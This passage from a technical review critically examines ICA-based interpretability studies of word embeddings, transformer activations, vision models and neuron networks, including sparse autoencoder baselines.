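The high values are not typical, since three of them (*blood*, *rabbi* and *dishes*) were drawn at random from the 50 most dependent of the 44,850 pairs. For the low values, Oyama and colleagues chose the partner whose value was closest to 1. For a component about international organizations, even the closest value was 1.073, so none of the other 299 components counts as independent of it.

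In two of the six low-dependence examples, the partner was an axis whose top words are *s*, *and*, *was*, *in* and *by*. Scores on this axis correlate strongly with word frequency, unlike scores on the other axes among the first 100. ICA can therefore isolate frequency on one axis instead of spreading it over many.

### How shared words raise the value

The words with the largest products $S_{ti}^2 S_{tj}^2$ usually belong to both themes. For *dna* and *acid* they are *ribose*, *deoxyribose* and *phosphodiester*, and for *greek* and *goddess* they are *demeter*, *hephaestus* and *hestia*. The product for *ribose* is 3,755.7, equivalent to a score of about 7.8 on each axis. If all 253,854 words in the vocabulary have equal weight, *ribose* adds only 0.015 to the average. The six words that Oyama and colleagues list for *dna* and *acid* account for about 5 percent of the average's excess over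 1, so most of the excess must come from many other words.

A small case shows the effect in numbers. Suppose that one word in ten concerns food and one in ten concerns drink. If the two properties were independent, 10 words in 1,000 would have both. Suppose that 20 do. With the scores from the earlier two-source example, 3 for words with a property and $-1/3$ for the rest, the two properties now have a correlation of 0.11. Whitening has to remove it, which changes the scores. On the whitened axes with the highest total kurtosis, they become:

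| Kind of word | Words per 1,000 | Scores on the two axes | Product of squares | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drink | 20 | 2.85 and 2.85 | 65.61 | 1.312 |
| Only one of them | 160 | 3.03 and −0.50 | 2.33 | 0.372 |
| Neither | 820 | −0.32 and −0.32 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| All words | 1,000 | | | 1.69 |

The shared words are 2 percent of the vocabulary and account for 78 percent of the value. With 30 shared words, the value would be 2.26. Rare properties need far less overlap to reach a value near 2. If each property belonged to one word in 100, one word in 10,000 would have both under independence, and two in 10,000 would be enough for a value of 1.97. Two themes can therefore have a value near 2 while sharing few words, as long as they share about twice as many as expected by chance.

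The table also shows a side effect of whitening. A word that concerns only food scores $-0.50$ on the drink axis, below words that concern neither food nor drink. The two properties are correlated in the vocabulary, and whitening removes that correlation from the scores by lowering some of them. *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* (2015) proposes a method that avoids this by estimating the components together with a matrix of their linear and higher-order correlations, without forcing the components to be uncorrelated. Oyama and colleagues kept the ordinary ICA axes and described the dependence between them afterwards.

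### A tree of components

Oyama and colleagues drew a maximum spanning tree to show the dependence among many components at once. They took the 150 components whose top words were most coherent by a distance-based intruder score, and gave the possible link between each pair a strength of $E(S_i^2 S_j^2)$. The tree connects all 150 components without loops and has the largest possible total strength. The algorithm that builds it adds links from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would close a loop.

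Neighboring components in the tree often form recognizable groups, such as one with *license*, *windows* and *cpu* and another with *spacecraft*, *aircraft* and *ship*. However, the tree shows only 149 of 11,175 possible links, and every component must have at least one, even if it has no strong partner.

They also tested whether dependent components have related meanings. For each of the 100 most skewed components, they gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o mini three lists of top five words: one from the component itself, one from a highly dependent component, and one from a random component among the 30 percent with the weakest dependence. They asked the model which of the last two lists was more related to the first. They asked each question twice, with those two lists swapped, which gave 200 answers per row.

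| Rank of the dependent component | Dependent component more related | Weakly dependent one more related | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 69.0% | 27.0% | 4.0% |
| 2nd | 65.0% | 33.0% | 2.0% |
| 3rd | 64.0% | 32.5% | 3.5% |
| 4th | 64.5% | 33.5% | 2.0% |
| 5th | 56.5% | 40.5% | 3.0% |

The result for the most dependent component is well above chance. The result for the fifth is less certain, because the 200 answers cover only 100 components. Even in the first row, the model chose a weakly dependent component more than a quarter of the time. Some of the dependence may have little to do with meaning, or five words may be too few to show the connection in meaning.

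### Sparsity or independence

If the components are dependent, something other than full independence must explain why ICA works on word vectors. Brain imaging researchers had argued over a similar question about functional MRI, which records activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain called voxels. ICA splits these recordings into spatial patterns, and the voxels correspond to the words in an embedding matrix.

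Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, tested two common algorithms, FastICA and InfoMax, on simulated patterns. Each pattern was a 100-by-100 grid of voxels, with values centered on 2 inside an active rectangle and on $-1$ elsewhere. Rectangles that cover 15 and 20 percent of the grid are independent if they overlap on exactly 3 percent of it. In one version of the simulation, both algorithms failed to separate these independent patterns but succeeded when the rectangles were moved apart, which made the patterns dependent. When the rectangles covered only 4 and 5 percent of the grid, both algorithms succeeded at every overlap.

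Daubechies and colleagues then scanned three people watching two flashing checkerboard wedges. The algorithms usually recovered the responses better when the analysis included more of the brain, so that the active regions were a smaller share of the data. It made little difference whether the wedges overlapped by the amount needed for independence. They concluded that the algorithms work because the patterns are sparse, with few voxels active in each.

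Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*. They pointed out that an ICA source is the whole grid, including the background, and that changing the size of the rectangle changes the distribution of the source's values. With medium and large rectangles, the distribution has two humps and almost no excess kurtosis. The original study used a version of FastICA that relied on kurtosis, so these distributions gave it almost no information for separating the sources. To separate this effect from the overlap, Calhoun and colleagues drew independent sources for every size. In the table, an error of 0 is perfect separation, and they count anything below 0.1 as good.

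| Active rectangle | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.038 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.146 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.310 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.018 |

A more flexible ICA algorithm, which does not assume heavy tails, kept the error below 0.05 in all four cases. FastICA did best with the very large rectangles, which are the least sparse by the 2009 definition. Calhoun and colleagues therefore concluded that sparsity does not explain the result.

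That last step depends on how sparsity is defined. With the distributions they used, kurtosis peaks when the rectangle covers about 95 percent of the grid. ICA first centers the data, which leaves only the 5 percent of voxels in the background far from zero. The very large rectangles are therefore sparse too in this sense, and Calhoun and colleagues themselves note that sparsity depends on where zero is placed. Heavy tails predict where FastICA succeeds in all four cases.

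The algebra behind varimax implies that, for whitened data, a rotation that raises the total kurtosis lowers the total higher-order correlation by the same amount. In the two-source example, turning the axes by 45 degrees halves the excess kurtosis and raises $E(y_1^2 y_2^2)$ from 1 to 3.56. So if kurtosis is used to measure both tail weight and dependence, the axes with the heaviest tails are also the least dependent. This holds only approximately for FastICA's usual $\log\cosh$ contrast.

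Calhoun and colleagues explain the simulations better, though their new experiments were all simulations and did not include the checkerboard scans. The practical warning from Daubechies and colleagues still applies to word axes. A clear theme at the top of an axis means that a group of words stands out there, but it is not evidence that the axis is independent of the others. The *dna* and *acid* axes are both easy to name despite a higher-order correlation of 2.323 between them.

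ICA may miss a property whose distribution is close to Gaussian by the measure it uses. By the earlier formula for yes-or-no properties, excess kurtosis is zero when about 21 percent of the words have the property. The $\log\cosh$ contrast is also almost zero at that share, about 0.00005, compared with 0.0089 for a property that one word in ten has. ICA could therefore fail to find an axis for a broad property shared by a fifth of the vocabulary, while easily finding one for a narrow topic such as ships.

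### Cosine similarity as a sum over axes

Some uses of ICA axes don't require independence, such as splitting the cosine similarity of two words into a sum of products, one per axis. In their 2024 study of cosine similarity, Yamagiwa and colleagues interpret each product as the meaning that the two words share on that axis. In the earlier example of *ultraviolet* and *light*, the spectrum axis supplies 0.296 of the total of 0.485, and the next largest products are 0.030 for chemistry, 0.022 for function words and 0.014 for boxing. *Light* scores 0.230 on the boxing axis, presumably because of weight classes such as light heavyweight. For *ultraviolet* and *spacecraft*, an axis for space supplies 0.155 of a total of 0.260.

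Removing the meaning *female* from the vector for *woman*, by setting its score on that axis to zero, made the vector more similar to those for *man* and *boy*.

When components are dependent, the number of large products can overstate how many separate things two words have in common. For example, two biochemical terms may both score high on a DNA axis and an acid axis, so one shared subject produces two large products. The sum of the products is still correct.

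### Which scores count as large

To decide which axes matter for a word, Yamagiwa and colleagues compared each score with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance $1/d$, $N(0, 1/d)$. With $d = 300$, its standard deviation is 0.058. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high under this distribution. Because each word has 300 scores, they multiplied the p-value by 300 (the Bonferroni correction) and selected the axis if the result was below 0.05. This selects scores above about 0.207.

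| Word | Axis | Score | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ultraviolet* | spectrum | 0.535 | $3.0 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| | chemistry | 0.265 | 0.00065 |
| | space | 0.220 | 0.021 |
| | biology | 0.142 | 1 |
| *light* | spectrum | 0.554 | $1.3 \times 10^{-19}$ |
| | function words | 0.379 | $8.0 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| | boxing | 0.230 | 0.010 |
| | chemistry | 0.114 | 1 |

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the product $z$ of two scores with the distribution it would have if both scores were independent draws from $N(0, 1/d)$. This distribution has density $(d/\pi)\,K_0(d|z|)$, where $K_0$ is a modified Bessel function, and standard deviation $1/d$, or 0.0033. The test selects the spectrum and chemistry axes for the pair. It selects the chemistry axis even though *light* on its own does not pass the test there, and they list this inconsistency among the limitations.

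The argument that a word's score on an axis follows $N(0, 1/d)$ starts with the cosine similarity of two random vectors with independent entries. This is a sum of many small terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to normal with variance $1/d$. A word's score is also a cosine similarity, between the word's vector and the axis. But in ICA coordinates the axis has a single nonzero entry, so the sum has only one term and the theorem doesn't apply. Yamagiwa and colleagues call the step from random vectors to an axis formal, and defend it by saying that the axis looks almost random in the original coordinates. However, ICA chose the axis because the scores on it are not normally distributed.

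The evidence offered for the assumption is a histogram that pools scores from all 300 axes and fits the normal curve closely. The inverse of the pooled scores' variance is 300.005, almost exactly $d$. This match is nearly automatic, because the squares of a word's 300 scores add up to 1 and so average 1/300 whatever the axes are. The PCA scores give 300.000.

The shape of the histogram is evidence about ordinary scores but provides little information about extreme ones. Suppose that on every axis, one word in 500 has a score of 0.35, six standard deviations above zero, and the rest are normally distributed with a slightly smaller spread. The excess kurtosis of each axis is then about 2.2, but the pooled histogram is only 3.5 percent taller at its peak than the normal curve, and the extra bump holds 0.2 percent of its area. Few people would notice either difference, yet under a normal distribution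 the probability of a score that high is about one in a billion. Pooling can also hide a few very heavy-tailed axes among many that are nearly normal.

The actual scores show the same gap. These GloVe vectors cover 400,000 words. If the words' scores on an axis were draws from $N(0, 1/300)$, the highest would be around 0.26. *Ultraviolet* and *light* each score more than twice that on the spectrum axis.

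The tiny p-value for *ultraviolet* therefore means that a vector pointing in a random direction would almost never lie so close to the spectrum axis. This is good evidence that the word's position there is not due to chance, but it does not measure how rare such scores are on that axis. A significant score also does not show that an axis has a meaning, since the first PCA axis passes the test for *light* with a score of 0.247 and PCA axes are hard to name. A significant score can also represent only a small part of the word's vector. The score of 0.220 on the space axis is significant but represents less than 5 percent of the squared length of *ultraviolet*. The correction covers the 300 axes of one word, not the whole vocabulary, so if all 400,000 vectors were random, nearly 20,000 of them would still have at least one selected axis.

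### Putting the axes in order

Sorting axes by skewness, the usual convention, places unrelated topics side by side. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2024), in *Axis Tour*, put related axes next to each other. They represented each axis by the average of its top 100 words' vectors, each scaled to length 1. Then they looked for the closed route through all 300 axes that maximizes the total cosine similarity between neighbors. This is a version of the traveling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. An existing solver computed a route in about a second.

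One stretch of the tour through the GloVe axes covers colors, light, space, airplanes, ships, storms, weather, natural landscapes and plants. The average cosine similarity between neighbors is 0.244, compared with 0.017 when the axes are ordered by skewness. The tour was certain to have the higher figure because it maximizes this similarity, but the size of the figure is informative. The average vector for an axis has its largest score on that axis, so two such averages are similar mainly when the top words of one axis also score on the other, or when both groups score on a third. The similarity between neighbors therefore comes mainly from the same shared words that raise the higher-order correlation. As a separate check, Yamagiwa and colleagues asked four GPT models whether a given axis was more related to the next axis on the tour or the next axis in the skewness order. All four chose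 the next axis on the tour more often.

An older method, topographic ICA, builds dependence between neighboring components into the model and estimates their order along with the axes. Axis Tour only reorders the existing ICA axes.

When the axes are arranged in a single line, each has only two neighbors, so related axes can be far apart. The order also depends on how many top words represent each axis. With one word per axis, the axis for *female* is next to those for film and awards because its top word is *actress*. The axes for France and musical instruments are far apart with 100 words per axis but close together with 1,000.

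The order can also be used to shorten vectors. Yamagiwa and colleagues cut the route into $p$ stretches of nearly equal length and replaced the axes in each stretch with their weighted sum, giving more skewed axes more weight. The table compares this method with keeping the first $p$ principal components or the $p$ most skewed ICA axes. The similarity score is the average rank correlation with human ratings over eight datasets, and the analogy score is the average accuracy over 30 tasks.

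| Test | $p$ | PCA | Most skewed ICA axes | Axis Tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | 5 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| | 20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| | 100 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Analogies | 20 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| | 100 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Axis Tour does much better than the other methods on word similarity with few dimensions, and about as well as PCA on analogies. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of axis order, because Axis Tour also merges all 300 axes while the other methods discard most of theirs. When Yamagiwa and colleagues merged the ICA axes in skewness order or in random order, both orders beat PCA on word similarity. With 50 and 100 dimensions, the random order did slightly better than the tour on analogies. Merging therefore accounts for part of the gain, although the tour was better or nearly as good in most cases.

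A test by Oyama and colleagues separates the two effects more cleanly. They averaged groups of ICA axes from the text8 vectors, choosing them either at random or from a spanning tree of all 300 components. Both versions merge every axis, so only the choice of groups differs. With 20 groups, the word similarity score was 0.23 for the tree and 0.17 for random groups. With 100 groups, the scores were 0.31 and 0.29. For PCA axes, the tree gained almost nothing over random groups, scoring 0.17 against 0.16 with 20 groups.

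## Shared axes in contextual models and image models

The axes for ships, meals and first names came from static vectors. In 2023, Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether ICA finds the same axes in contextual vectors and in image models.

### BERT and fastText

They ran sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark through BERT-base until they had 100,000 tokens, including the markers that BERT adds around its input. Each token has a vector with 768 coordinates, so ICA returned 768 components. They matched these to the 300 components of the English fastText vectors from the language study.

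A common word has many rows in the BERT data but only one in fastText. Each occurrence was therefore paired with the word's fastText vector and given a weight of $1/k$, where $k$ is the word's number of occurrences, so that every word had the same total weight. The greedy procedure from the language study then matched each of the 300 fastText axes with a different BERT axis, leaving 468 of the 768 BERT axes unmatched.

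The five best-matched pairs concerned first names, community, ships and the sea, verbs, and numbers. The community axis, with words such as *people* and *those*, was weaker than the others even in fastText.

A contextual axis can score the same word differently in different sentences, which a static axis cannot do. For example, *shore* scores high on the axis for ships and the sea in a report of coastguards searching the shore and in the name of Sydney's North Shore. It scores almost zero as a verb in a sentence about companies that raised capital to "shore up their finances". In their 2024 study of cosine similarity, Yamagiwa and colleagues looked at the other axes for these three tokens. The verb scores high on an axis with *curb*, *prevent* and *avoid* and on another with *makes*, *allowed* and *forcing*. The Sydney occurrence also scores high on an axis for Australia. The cosine similarity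 of the two nouns is 0.299, while the verb's similarity to them is 0.054 and 0.128.

This dependence on context limits how well a BERT axis can match a fastText axis, on which a word always has the same score. Whatever the fastText axis, the correlation $r$ obeys

$$|r| \le \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the words' average scores}}{\text{total variance of the scores}}} .$$

If half of the variance on a BERT axis comes from differences between occurrences of the same word, its correlation with a fastText axis cannot exceed 0.71. Axes on which a word scores about the same in every sentence are therefore more likely to be matched. The 468 unmatched axes may include those that depend most on context, and a comparison with fastText provides little information about them.

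### Four language models and GloVe

The 2024 study extended the comparison to four transformers: BERT-base, RoBERTa-base, and GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, which predict the next token. All four have 12 layers, 768 dimensions and 110 to 160 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Yamagiwa and colleagues took 50,000 vectors from each model, with at most ten per token so that common words would not dominate. They ran ICA separately on each model's vectors and matched the axes to those of the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors.

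They report more than 100 axes with a common meaning across all five sets of vectors, and none when they used PCA instead. Their evidence is a heatmap of the 100 best-matched axes, with five words for each. They give no correlations for these matches, so it is hard to judge how strongly the axes agree. For each word, they show only the occurrence with the highest score on the matched axis. This rule would show a coastal occurrence of *shore* in the earlier BERT data and leave out its use as a verb. The 2023 heatmap is fairer in this respect because it shows three randomly chosen occurrences of each word.

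Neither study reports which layer its vectors came from. The layer matters because 北野 and colleagues found that the top words on M2M100's axes are similar in spelling near the input and become similar in meaning only from about layer 7.

The sparsity of static vectors carries over to these models. Yamagiwa and colleagues sorted the scores on each axis from highest to lowest and averaged the sorted lists over all axes. The ICA scores were higher than the PCA scores for about the first 1,000 of the 50,000 tokens. When they sorted the scores within each token's vector instead, the ICA scores were higher for about the first ten of the 768 axes.

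ICA is also more likely to find false spikes in contextual vectors. The kurtosis that a single row of noise can add to an axis, estimated earlier as $d^2/n$, rises from 1.8 for the fastText vectors to 5.9 for 768 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, and to 11.8 for 50,000 tokens. High kurtosis is therefore weaker evidence that an axis is real. Matching axes with those from GloVe helps, because an axis that only points at one odd token is unlikely to correlate with a GloVe axis.

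One example suggests that the models share some axes only loosely. It uses the tokens *ultraviolet* and *light* from a sentence about tanning salons. In Pythia, an axis for light accounts for 0.388 of the two tokens' cosine similarity of 0.699. In GPT-2, a similar axis accounts for 0.186 of a similarity of 0.576. In BERT and RoBERTa, the five strongest axes for the same occurrence of *ultraviolet* include one for color but none labeled as light.

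The Pythia axis may also be very narrow, because eight of its top ten tokens are occurrences of *ultraviolet* or *light*. Yamagiwa and colleagues put sentences containing *ultraviolet* at the front of their data to make sure the word appeared, and this may have helped create the axis.

### Images and words

For the image experiment, Yamagiwa and colleagues took 100 photographs from each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images. They ran all 100,000 photographs through each of five vision models and saved the vectors from the second-to-last layer.

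| Model | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 768 |
| Swin-S | 768 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 |
| ResMLP-12 | 384 |
| RegNetY-200MF | 368 |

Matching the vision models to each other is simple because they all process the same photographs. Each of the other four models was matched to ViT-Base. Of ViT-Base's 768 ICA axes, 276 had a matching axis in all four.

That number is hard to interpret on its own, because greedy matching gives every axis of the smaller model a partner. If the partners were random, ResMLP would use half of the ViT axes, ResNet two-thirds, RegNetY 48 percent and Swin all of them. About

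$$768 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times 0.48 \approx 123$$

axes would then have a partner in every model. The actual figure is more than twice as high, but for PCA it is higher still, at 292. The case for ICA rests instead on the correlations. On the 100 best-matched axes of ViT and ResMLP, the heatmap shows a clear pattern of matched pairs for ICA and a blurred one for PCA.

Yamagiwa and colleagues linked the images to fastText through the class names. They split a name such as "king snake, kingsnake" into words, looked up *king* and *snake* in the fastText vocabulary, and paired each word with the 100 photographs of that class. These pairings are noisy, because a photograph of a king snake has little to do with kings. Even so, one of the best-matched axes concerns alcohol. Photographs of beer and bottles score high on it in ViT, ResMLP, Swin and RegNetY, and the words *beer*, *bottle*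 and *wine* score high on the matching fastText axis.

The reference model's weights come from CLIP, a system trained to match images with their captions, so its axes might resemble those of word vectors only because it had already learned from text. Yamagiwa and colleagues counter that ResMLP and Swin, which are not CLIP models, also align well with ViT and fastText.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete. They matched the ResMLP and Swin axes to ViT, and only the ViT axes directly to fastText. Two axes that both correlate with a third may not correlate with each other. If one axis correlates at 0.6 with a second, and the second at 0.6 with a third, the correlation between the first and the third can be as low as $-0.28$. The heatmap suggests that the agreement carries over for many axes, but direct correlations between ResMLP and fastText would show whether it does.

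Language can also enter an image model through class labels, not only through captions. A classifier learns to separate photographs into classes that people have chosen and named, and its second-to-last layer has to make those classes easy to tell apart. Classifiers with similar labels could therefore develop similar axes even if their designs are very different. A vision model trained without captions or labels would be a better test of whether images alone lead to these axes.

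### What matching the best pairs can hide

All three comparisons keep the best matches from a large number of pairs and display only the best of those. As in the language study, chance would produce only small correlations between fastText and BERT. The link between images and words is based on less data, because the 100 photographs of a class all share the same words. With 1,000 independent words, the highest chance correlation would be about 0.14, and heavy tails could raise it.

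The larger problem is that the best-matched pairs are weak evidence about the other axes. The BERT heatmap covers 100 of the 768 BERT axes, or 13 percent. Only the BERT half of its pattern is evidence of agreement, because the words shown were chosen for having the highest fastText scores.

The PCA control rules out the matching procedure as the explanation, as it did in the language study, but it cannot show whether two matched ICA axes correlate across most of the vocabulary or only a small part of it. Suppose one word in 100 concerns ships, and this property accounts for half of the variance on each of two axes, while unrelated noise accounts for the rest. The axes would have a correlation of 0.5 over the whole vocabulary, but zero over the 99 percent of words that do not concern ships. PCA axes rarely have such a small, extreme group, so they rarely match in this way. Recomputing the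 correlations without the top words would show whether the ICA axes also correlate over the rest of the vocabulary.

### Networks of neurons

ICA can also group a model's neurons instead of its tokens. In the studies described so far, the rows of the data matrix were words, tokens or images, and ICA maximized the independence of the scores across those rows. Brain imaging researchers often use voxels as the rows and moments in time as the columns. The equivalent for a language model has neurons as rows and tokens as columns. Each component then has one value per neuron, and the neurons with the largest values form a "functional network". Independence now means that a neuron's value in one network gives no information about its value in another.

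Unlike ordinary ICA, this version depends on the choice of coordinates. Ordinary ICA treats tokens as rows, and whitening undoes any invertible linear change of coordinates, so the scores stay the same. With neurons as rows, rotating the coordinates replaces every neuron with a mixture of neurons, which changes the networks. The method therefore assumes that single neurons are meaningful units.

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. Its "neurons" are the coordinates of the feedforward outputs in all layers together, 9,216 in GPT-2. In its equations, the components are still independent across tokens, and the networks come from the mixing matrix, which corresponds to the writing directions. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving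 Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, switched to independence across neurons by adopting CanICA, a brain imaging method.

To test whether networks recur, the first study extracted ten template networks from 100 pooled texts, then ran ICA on each of 100 other texts. It counted two networks as a match when their shared neurons made up more than 20 percent of the distinct neurons in the two combined. Two networks of 30 neurons each match if they share at least 11. Across four kinds of text, there were 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen and 19 in ChatGLM3. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models spread processing across more networks, so ten components per text are too few. Less stable networks in the larger models would produce the same pattern.

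The main evidence that the networks matter comes from masking, or switching off neurons' outputs. The table compares masking all ten networks, which contain less than 2 percent of GPT-2's neurons, with masking a random 15 percent of its neurons. The scores are accuracies, except for SQuAD, where the F1 score measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | No masking | Random 15% | Ten networks |
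|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative review) | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.544 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.681 |
| AG News (topic of a news item) | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.556 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| SQuAD (answering questions about a text) | 0.340 | 0.315 | 0.134 |

Some networks affect accuracy more than others. On AG News, masking one network of 36 neurons lowered accuracy to 0.575, but masking another with 72 neurons left it at 0.847. Four of the ten networks caused large drops when masked, and the other six lowered accuracy by about two percentage points or less.

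In the larger models, masking all ten networks did more general damage. Qwen's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 0.844 to zero. Guessing between the two answers would score about 0.5, so a zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, not that it had lost the ability to classify sentiment. When Liu and colleagues masked single networks in ChatGLM3 and asked for a summary, some outputs were fragments or a number repeated over and over.

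Random neurons are a weak control for these results. Each component has variance 1, so a neuron whose output varies widely tends to have large entries in the mixing matrix. Selecting the largest entries may therefore pick out the most variable neurons, whether or not they work as a group. A fairer control would mask the same number of highly variable neurons.

The pruning study comes closer to such a comparison. It standardized each neuron, ran CanICA separately on each layer, and removed neurons that belonged to none of the networks CanICA found. It compared this method with others, including FLAP, which ranks neurons by how much their outputs fluctuate. With 20 percent of Vicuna-7B removed, and without a correction term that FLAP normally adds, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 54.2 percent for CanICA and 52.8 percent for FLAP. The full model scored 59.2 percent. Grouping neurons seems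 to help a little, but far less than the contrast with random masking suggests.

The group's latest study is also the hardest to reconcile with the idea that axes are widely shared. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used networks to detect whether one model derives from another. They extracted 64 networks from each model, averaged the activity of each network's neurons at every token, and computed rank correlations between the two models' networks. The score is the highest of the 4,096 correlations, averaged over ten texts.

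LLaMA2 and its chat version scored 0.949. The chat version scored only 0.302 with Amber and 0.206 with OpenLLaMA, which have the same architecture but were trained from scratch on other data. Each score is for the best of 4,096 pairs, which makes the low scores more informative because no other pair scored higher.

The low scores do not directly contradict the word-based matches, because the average activity of a group of neurons is a different quantity from a token's score on an ICA axis. The formula also compares two models token by token, but models from different families often split the same text differently, which could lower the correlation even if their networks behaved alike. Matching the token-based ICA components of LLaMA2 and Amber word by word would avoid both problems.

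## ICA as a baseline in the first sparse autoencoder studies

In research on sparse autoencoders, ICA first appeared as a baseline. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on the activations of small language models and used other language models to score how easy the features were to describe. Autoencoder features scored highest on average, followed by ICA features. Later papers often cite the study as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), following the conference version's author order.

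These studies were motivated by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, which works only if few features are active at once. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge pointed out in the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* that many of the best-known methods for extracting features, including ICA, return at most $d$ directions from a $d$-dimensional space. If superposition is real, ordinary ICA therefore cannot find all the features.

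### Scoring a direction by its explanation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, devised the scoring method for single neurons. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to directions in activation space:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Compute the direction's activation on every token and rescale it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
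2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, with the value for each token.
3. Ask GPT-4 to explain in words when the direction is active.
4. Give this explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five random.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This is the score.

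The first five autoencoder features in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the second as "actions performed by a subject or object" and the third as the letter W and words that begin with it. Given this spread in scores, an average over 150 features has a margin of error of about 0.05.

A feature can score low because its explanation is poor. In a preliminary report that the researchers posted on a forum before the paper, one feature responded to dollar, pound and euro signs. GPT-4's explanation mentioned only the dollar sign, and the feature scored 0.38.

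The ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, and random fragments alone would seldom include a strong activation of a rare feature. Adding top fragments solves that problem but can make a coarse explanation look good. Suppose that a direction averages 8 on the tokens of the top fragments and 2 on those of the random fragments, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A judge that predicts 8 for every token of the first group and 2 for every token of the second gets a correlation of

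$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.95,$$

without predicting any of the variation inside a fragment. The preliminary report contains real cases of this. Some directions in the residual stream stayed high throughout passages full of numbers, so an explanation that mentioned numbers was enough to tell those passages from random text.

### The ranking

The scoring used Pythia-70M, which has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. In the paper's main comparison, the autoencoders had 1,024 features, twice the number of dimensions. The baselines were ICA, PCA, random directions and the model's own coordinates, which in the feedforward layers are single neurons. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions from each method. The paper plots the average scores but doesn't list the values, so the table gives only their order.

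| Study | Activations | Fragments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary report | Feedforward, layer 1 | Top and random | Autoencoder ahead; ICA and PCA no better than single neurons |
| | Residual stream, layer 2 | Top and random | Autoencoder no better than raw coordinates |
| | | Top only | Autoencoder ahead of all baselines |
| | | Random only | Autoencoder ahead of all baselines |
| Paper | Residual stream, all layers | Top and random | Autoencoder far ahead in early layers, similar to ICA in layer 4, little better than the baselines in layer 5 |
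| | | Random only | Lower scores; autoencoder still ahead, especially in early layers |

The raw coordinates of the residual stream were clearly more interpretable than random directions in the preliminary test of layer 2, but not in the paper. The ranking of the weaker methods therefore seems to depend on details of the setup.

The shrinking lead in later layers could mean that autoencoders work less well there. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that later features are more complex and are often best explained by their effect on the model's output, but GPT-4 saw only the input text. For example, one feature in the last layer promotes a closing parenthesis as the next token, which is easier to see from the output than from the preceding words.

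On feedforward activations, the paper's results were mixed. Many autoencoder features were more interpretable than neurons, but many others never became active at all.

### Kurtosis and the scores

Autoencoder features with heavier tails tended to score higher. In their text, Cunningham and colleagues report that the score has a correlation of 0.19 with skewness and 0.24 with kurtosis, but their table lists 0.20 and 0.15. The mean and variance of a feature's activations had almost no correlation with its score (−0.09 and 0.02).

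Their explanation resembles the usual argument for ICA. Small contributions from many other features add up to roughly Gaussian interference, so a direction that matches a real feature stands out because its values have a heavy-tailed distribution. They also cite earlier work that reformulated finding sparse dictionaries as finding directions with a large sum of fourth powers, the quantity varimax maximizes. They conclude that this is why ICA did best among the baselines.

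The link is weak, however. Even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variance in the scores. The calculation also pools all layers and dictionaries of five sizes. If kurtosis falls with depth, as the scores did, part of the correlation could come from differences between layers.

Kurtosis alone cannot explain why autoencoders beat ICA either, since Liu and Han later found higher kurtosis on ICA directions than on autoencoder decoder directions in other models. They suggest that high kurtosis is associated with narrow, local patterns, which are easy to recognize from a few examples.

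### How fair the comparison was

The researchers found no working GPU version of ICA, so they ran scikit-learn's version on a CPU. One of them later wrote that they had run ICA on roughly a million examples, 10 to 50 times fewer than they used for the autoencoders. The paper reports about 4 million activations for the residual stream and 1 million for the feedforward layers, and describes both as 2 gigabytes. At two bytes per number, 2 gigabytes would hold about 2 million residual-stream vectors, so the true number may lie between the two accounts. Training the autoencoders on 5 to 50 million vectors took under an hour on one GPU.

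The shortage of data probably mattered less than it seems. With 512 dimensions and a million vectors, one row of noise can add only 0.26 to an axis's kurtosis, by the earlier estimate of $d^2/n$. Liu and Han later used a million vectors per layer for much larger models. The preliminary report's ICA run, however, used only about 65,000 vectors. For 2,048 feedforward neurons, $d^2/n$ is about 65, so ICA could easily have fitted noise, and its poor result there is weak evidence against the method.

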